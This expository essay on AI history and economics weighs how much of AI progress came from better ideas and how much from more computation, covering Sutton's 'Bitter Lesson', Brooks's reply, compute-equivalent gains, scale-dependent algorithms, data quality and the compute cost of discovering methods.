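On old hardware, an older kind of chess program was more efficient than the newest kind. Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8, the older kind, could play at that level with about half the computation.

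### What the programmers already knew

All these experiments start from known methods, so they leave out the work of discovering them. Boureille knew that transformers worked, and he chose a task that Google's software for the original transformer already included as a test. Before writing the PDP-11 version, he built prototypes on a modern computer, where a checking tool could stop the calculation whenever a number went outside its expected range. He had help from AI tools and did most of the tuning on a modern emulator of the PDP-11, so the 5.5 minutes cover only the final run.

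A researcher in the 1970s would have had to choose the step sizes without these advantages. Trying five step sizes for each of the three groups of weights gives 125 combinations. At 6.5 hours per run, testing them all would have taken 34 days of uninterrupted computer time, even if the researcher had already thought of attention and written the program correctly.

Mistakes would also have been hard to recognise. The developer of the Commodore 64 program at first divided the attention scores by a number eight times too large. This made the scores so close that every position received the same share of attention, and the network could not focus on any of them. Someone who knows that attention works will look for an arithmetic error, but someone testing the idea for the first time might reasonably conclude that it is bad, as Hinton briefly did with backpropagation after looking at the weights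 of his first network.

The objection matters less for exclusive-or, which needs so few operations that researchers in the 1960s could have tried many versions of backpropagation, even on a slow machine. They were discouraged mainly by the belief that neurons send only ones and zeros, so Xortran is good evidence that an idea was missing. The objection is stronger against Hippke's chess result. Stockfish's developers could test their changes on computers more than a thousand times as fast as a 486, and nobody knows how many of those changes they would have found without such machines.

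Boureille also made the larger claim that a Cray X-MP, a 1984 supercomputer, could have trained a language model with 7 to 10 million weights in about six months. The arithmetic is plausible. At 800 million to a billion operations per second, and six operations per weight for each token, the Cray could have processed 260 to 300 million tokens in that time. But that many tokens would have required about a billion letters of machine-readable text, three years before NETtalk learned from a text of 1,024 words. Someone would also have had to reserve one of the world's fastest computers for half a year to test a method with no record of success.

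Karpathy built a small transformer with about as many weights as the 1989 digit reader, using about as much computation, and could not get it to read digits as well as the older design. The transformer would have lost a fair test on 1989 hardware, and a trial that small might have led researchers to abandon it.

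## How much of the later progress came from ideas and how much from computation

Transformers did poorly in Karpathy's small test, yet the leading language models of 2026 use them. The value of an idea can evidently depend on the size of the computer, but researchers have only recently tried to measure this effect. The current debate began in March 2019 with two short essays, neither of which measured how much ideas had contributed.

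### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

The first essay was *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, who had helped to design the 1983 pole balancer. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher's computing budget hardly changes during a project, so building in what people know about the task is a quick way to get better results. Soon afterwards far more computation is available, but the built-in knowledge has made the program too complicated to make full use of it. Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

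His evidence comes from four fields. Deep search beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined large-scale search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation. In computer vision, researchers replaced edge detectors and other hand-designed features with features that networks learned.

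These examples are good evidence that hand-built knowledge becomes less useful over time, but weaker evidence that computation mattered more than ideas, because the winning systems in Go, speech and vision also needed new methods. Faster computers alone had not produced good Go programs. Sutton's lesson is mostly advice about which ideas to look for, and both Moravec and McCarthy could have accepted much of it.

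Rodney Brooks, who had worked on the walking robot Genghis, replied six days later with *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He pointed out that the most celebrated vision networks depend on convolution, the kind of weight sharing that the 1989 postcode reader used. People designed convolution, and Brooks thought a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn it from examples. Sutton's own essay lists convolution among the few things still built into modern vision networks, but he and Brooks disagree about how much credit it deserves.

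Brooks also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network had not learned from tens of millions of training images how an object's true colour relates to its colour on camera. Larger training sets might fix this, but Brooks regarded collecting and labelling them as another way of building in human knowledge. He wanted researchers to count everything a method requires, including human ingenuity and electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

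Brooks expected slower improvement in chips to hold back Sutton's approach, but it did not. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts the improvement in computation per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, far short of the fivefold annual growth in the training compute of the largest language models. Companies made up most of the difference by spending more.

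### Measuring an idea in units of computation

The compute-equivalent gain measures how many times as much computation an old method would need to match a new one. If the old method needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is 3. A laboratory can use the new method to reach the same score with a third of the computation, or it can use the same amount of computation and reach the score that the old method would have reached with three times as much.

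Researchers define effective compute as actual computation multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a laboratory's computation grows 1,000-fold in ten years and better methods bring a tenfold gain, its effective compute grows 10,000-fold. That is four tenfold steps, three from computation and one from ideas, so ideas account for a quarter of the growth.

Early estimates suggested that ideas contributed a great deal. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), Hernandez and Brown found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet's image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. On the postcode reader's workstation, that would have cut the training time from 2,600 years to about 60. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated a 22,000-fold gain from ideas between 2012 and 2023.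 That is 4.3 tenfold steps, compared with about seven from computation, so ideas supplied nearly two-fifths of the growth in effective compute.

Ho and colleagues took the results of hundreds of published language models and attributed the improvement that computation did not explain to better methods. They did not test any ideas separately. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho concedes that the calculation assumed every laboratory's methods were equally good at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times too high. Across all the studies Ho collected, the error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

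### What small language models gained

To test the ideas directly, Gundlach and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 3.6 million weights, to predict the next token in web text. Then they replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, often an older one, and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach the same loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The target loss was 5.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 200. Giving all 50,257 possible tokens equal probability produces a loss of 10.8.

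| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a version of Adam, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of representing each token's position | 1.44 |
| A newer type of unit | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for shrinking the step size | less than 1.05 |

Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. A direct comparison of a complete modern transformer with an older kind of network found only a 7.9-fold gain. The proposed explanation is that components are suited to one another. A Ford Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so comparing it with a newer engine in a modern car would exaggerate the newer engine's contribution.

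Some improvements were too hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. With these estimates included, the total is about 76, almost 300 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000.

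Even a 76-fold gain improves performance less than it seems to. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate that halving a language model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute. They also show that the choice of score affects whether small budgets appear to catch up. As methods and chips improve, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up on a test scored out of 100 per cent, because the leader cannot score any higher than that. But the leader's advantage keeps growing if the score is the number of times the error rate has halved.

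### Why the same idea is worth more on a larger machine

The older kind of network in this comparison was the LSTM ("long short-term memory"), a leading design for language before the transformer. It reads text one token at a time and carries a summary of what it has read. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. Switching to transformers is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of computation.

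Gundlach and colleagues fitted a power law to the results for each design. C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because text is never fully predictable:

transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer has the larger multiplier, which is a disadvantage when C is small. But every tenfold increase in computation removes 19 per cent of its avoidable loss, compared with 14 per cent of the LSTM's. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's gain over an LSTM that uses C operations:

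gain = C^0.28 ÷ 4,200

| LSTM's training compute (FLOP) | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (extrapolated) | 10¹³ | 1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²² (extrapolated) | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

The middle rows differ slightly from the measured 7.9 and 29 because the published exponents are rounded.

The first row, at 10¹³ FLOP, or about what TD-Gammon's training took, extrapolates far below the data. The curves rest on results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, more than 500 times Epoch AI's estimate for TD-Gammon, and even the tests of single components compare networks at about 10¹⁵. The row therefore isn't good evidence that a researcher with a good workstation in 1992 would have gained nothing from transformers. The formula also fails well before it reaches the smaller systems of the 1980s. At NETtalk's 30 billion operations, it gives the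 transformer a loss of 11.0, worse than giving every token equal probability. These experiments show that an idea's value can depend on scale, but we cannot tell from them what any modern idea would have been worth on a VAX.

Extrapolating upwards is also risky. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the computation typical of notable models in 2023. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and dividing computation better between network size and the amount of text accounts for another factor of 3.7. An influential 2020 recipe implied that, with 100 times the computation, a network should be 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" recipe raised both about tenfold. The older recipe wasted little computation on small runs but a good deal on large ones.

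Those two changes make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. If the estimated difference between the two exponents is off by up to a quarter in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Ho finds the argument plausible but objects to extending results from small networks across several orders of magnitude.

If the pattern is right, the share of progress due to ideas has no single value. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, gives an example. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025 only because networks got larger, with no new ideas. A statistical estimate like Ho's would still credit methods with a tenfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues find the same problem in their own figures. The efficiency of modern mixture-of-experts transformers rises by 63 per cent a year as computation grows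 when measured against LSTMs, but does not rise when measured against ordinary transformers. The gain required both the idea and the computation, so any division of credit between them is partly a convention.

The convention matters less on a small budget, because the large gains that depend on scale don't occur there. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

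More recent evidence suggests that they may have understated the effect of scale by treating mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that found larger gains, 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in one and 7-fold at 10²² in the other. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with computation.

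### Better data as a third factor

Some of the progress these estimates attribute to methods may come from data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested it a year later in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models with different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, while the newest recipe gave only 3.7-fold. As with Gundlach's components, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Changing both gave a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years, rather than 44-fold.

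The better text was partly the product of ideas. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The makers of the 2025 collection trained a program to predict which pages would improve a model and kept those. Pomerleau had likewise improved ALVINN by finding a better way to choose and reuse pictures. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. They warn against dismissing work on the recipes, because much of it kept large training runs from breaking down.

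A second check compares the cost of training a complete system then and now. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Karpathy's nanochat program now trains a model that performs as well for $73, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the reduction might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from tuning the program to the hardware, and 8 from better text. These factors are a guess made to fit the total, but the one for learning methods is well below the thousands that the earlier estimates implied.

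### Whether scarcity would have led to different ideas

Everything measured so far comes from a field whose computers were growing quickly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argue that this may explain why its ideas favour large scale. They begin with the usual assumption, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute:

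capability = A × T

In this formula a better method helps equally at any scale. They consider it refuted by Gundlach's results, and offer an extreme alternative:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 changes nothing until the laboratory gets a bigger computer. If AI worked this way, new ideas would soon stop increasing capability in a field that had only small computers.

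But researchers choose what to work on partly by how much computation they expect to have, which economists call directed technical change. Those who expect more next year look for methods that will use it and have little reason to look for ones that make the most of a fixed budget. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that a field under a lasting limit on computation might have developed methods that used small training runs ever more efficiently, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

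Some evidence suggests that an idea can help more at small scale than at large scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training text helped at small amounts of computation, but with enough computation it was best not to filter at all. The decades before 1990 are also a partial test, because most researchers then had little prospect of running their programs on a much faster machine. They found efficient methods, including alpha-beta pruning and shared weights, but left backpropagation almost unused for years, although it needed little enough computation to try on small problems. Limited computation gave them a reason to look for efficient methods but did not guarantee that they would recognise one.

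Large machines can make a good idea easier to recognise. Forethought points out that at the scale of 2026, even a badly written transformer would obviously beat an LSTM, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a well-written one. On a small machine, the same mistakes could hide the advantage completely, so a carefully tuned older method would win. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might do worse than their rivals on small machines and better on large ones.

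### How much computation it takes to find a method

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated how much computation people used to develop new methods. He listed 36 innovations that went into two openly available language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. For each innovation, he added up the computation used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

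| Innovation | Year | Computation used in the experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of dividing text into tokens | 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Chinchilla recipe | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Many of these amounts are small by the standards of 2025. About half of the innovations needed no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, and about half could have been developed on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though most still needed large machines for testing. Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone would probably not dramatically slow the discovery of methods.

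The experiments that persuaded people to adopt transformers were far beyond any computer of the 1980s. At a billion operations per second, a Cray X-MP would have needed almost 1,300 years to repeat the experiments in the original transformer paper. Eight H100s perform about as many operations per second as 600,000 honeybee brains, by the middle estimate from counting synapses.

Barnett's totals may understate or overstate how much computation discovery requires. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier research that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. But researchers with plenty of computation had little reason to use less, and might have managed with smaller, shorter experiments. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of training, the computation used also grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper.

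Failed and exploratory experiments may be the largest omission. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If that is typical, finding out how to train a model now takes far more computation than the final training run.

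It is still unclear how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computation. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative price of the two, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a laboratory test it directly by giving its teams random amounts of computation and staff and comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both.
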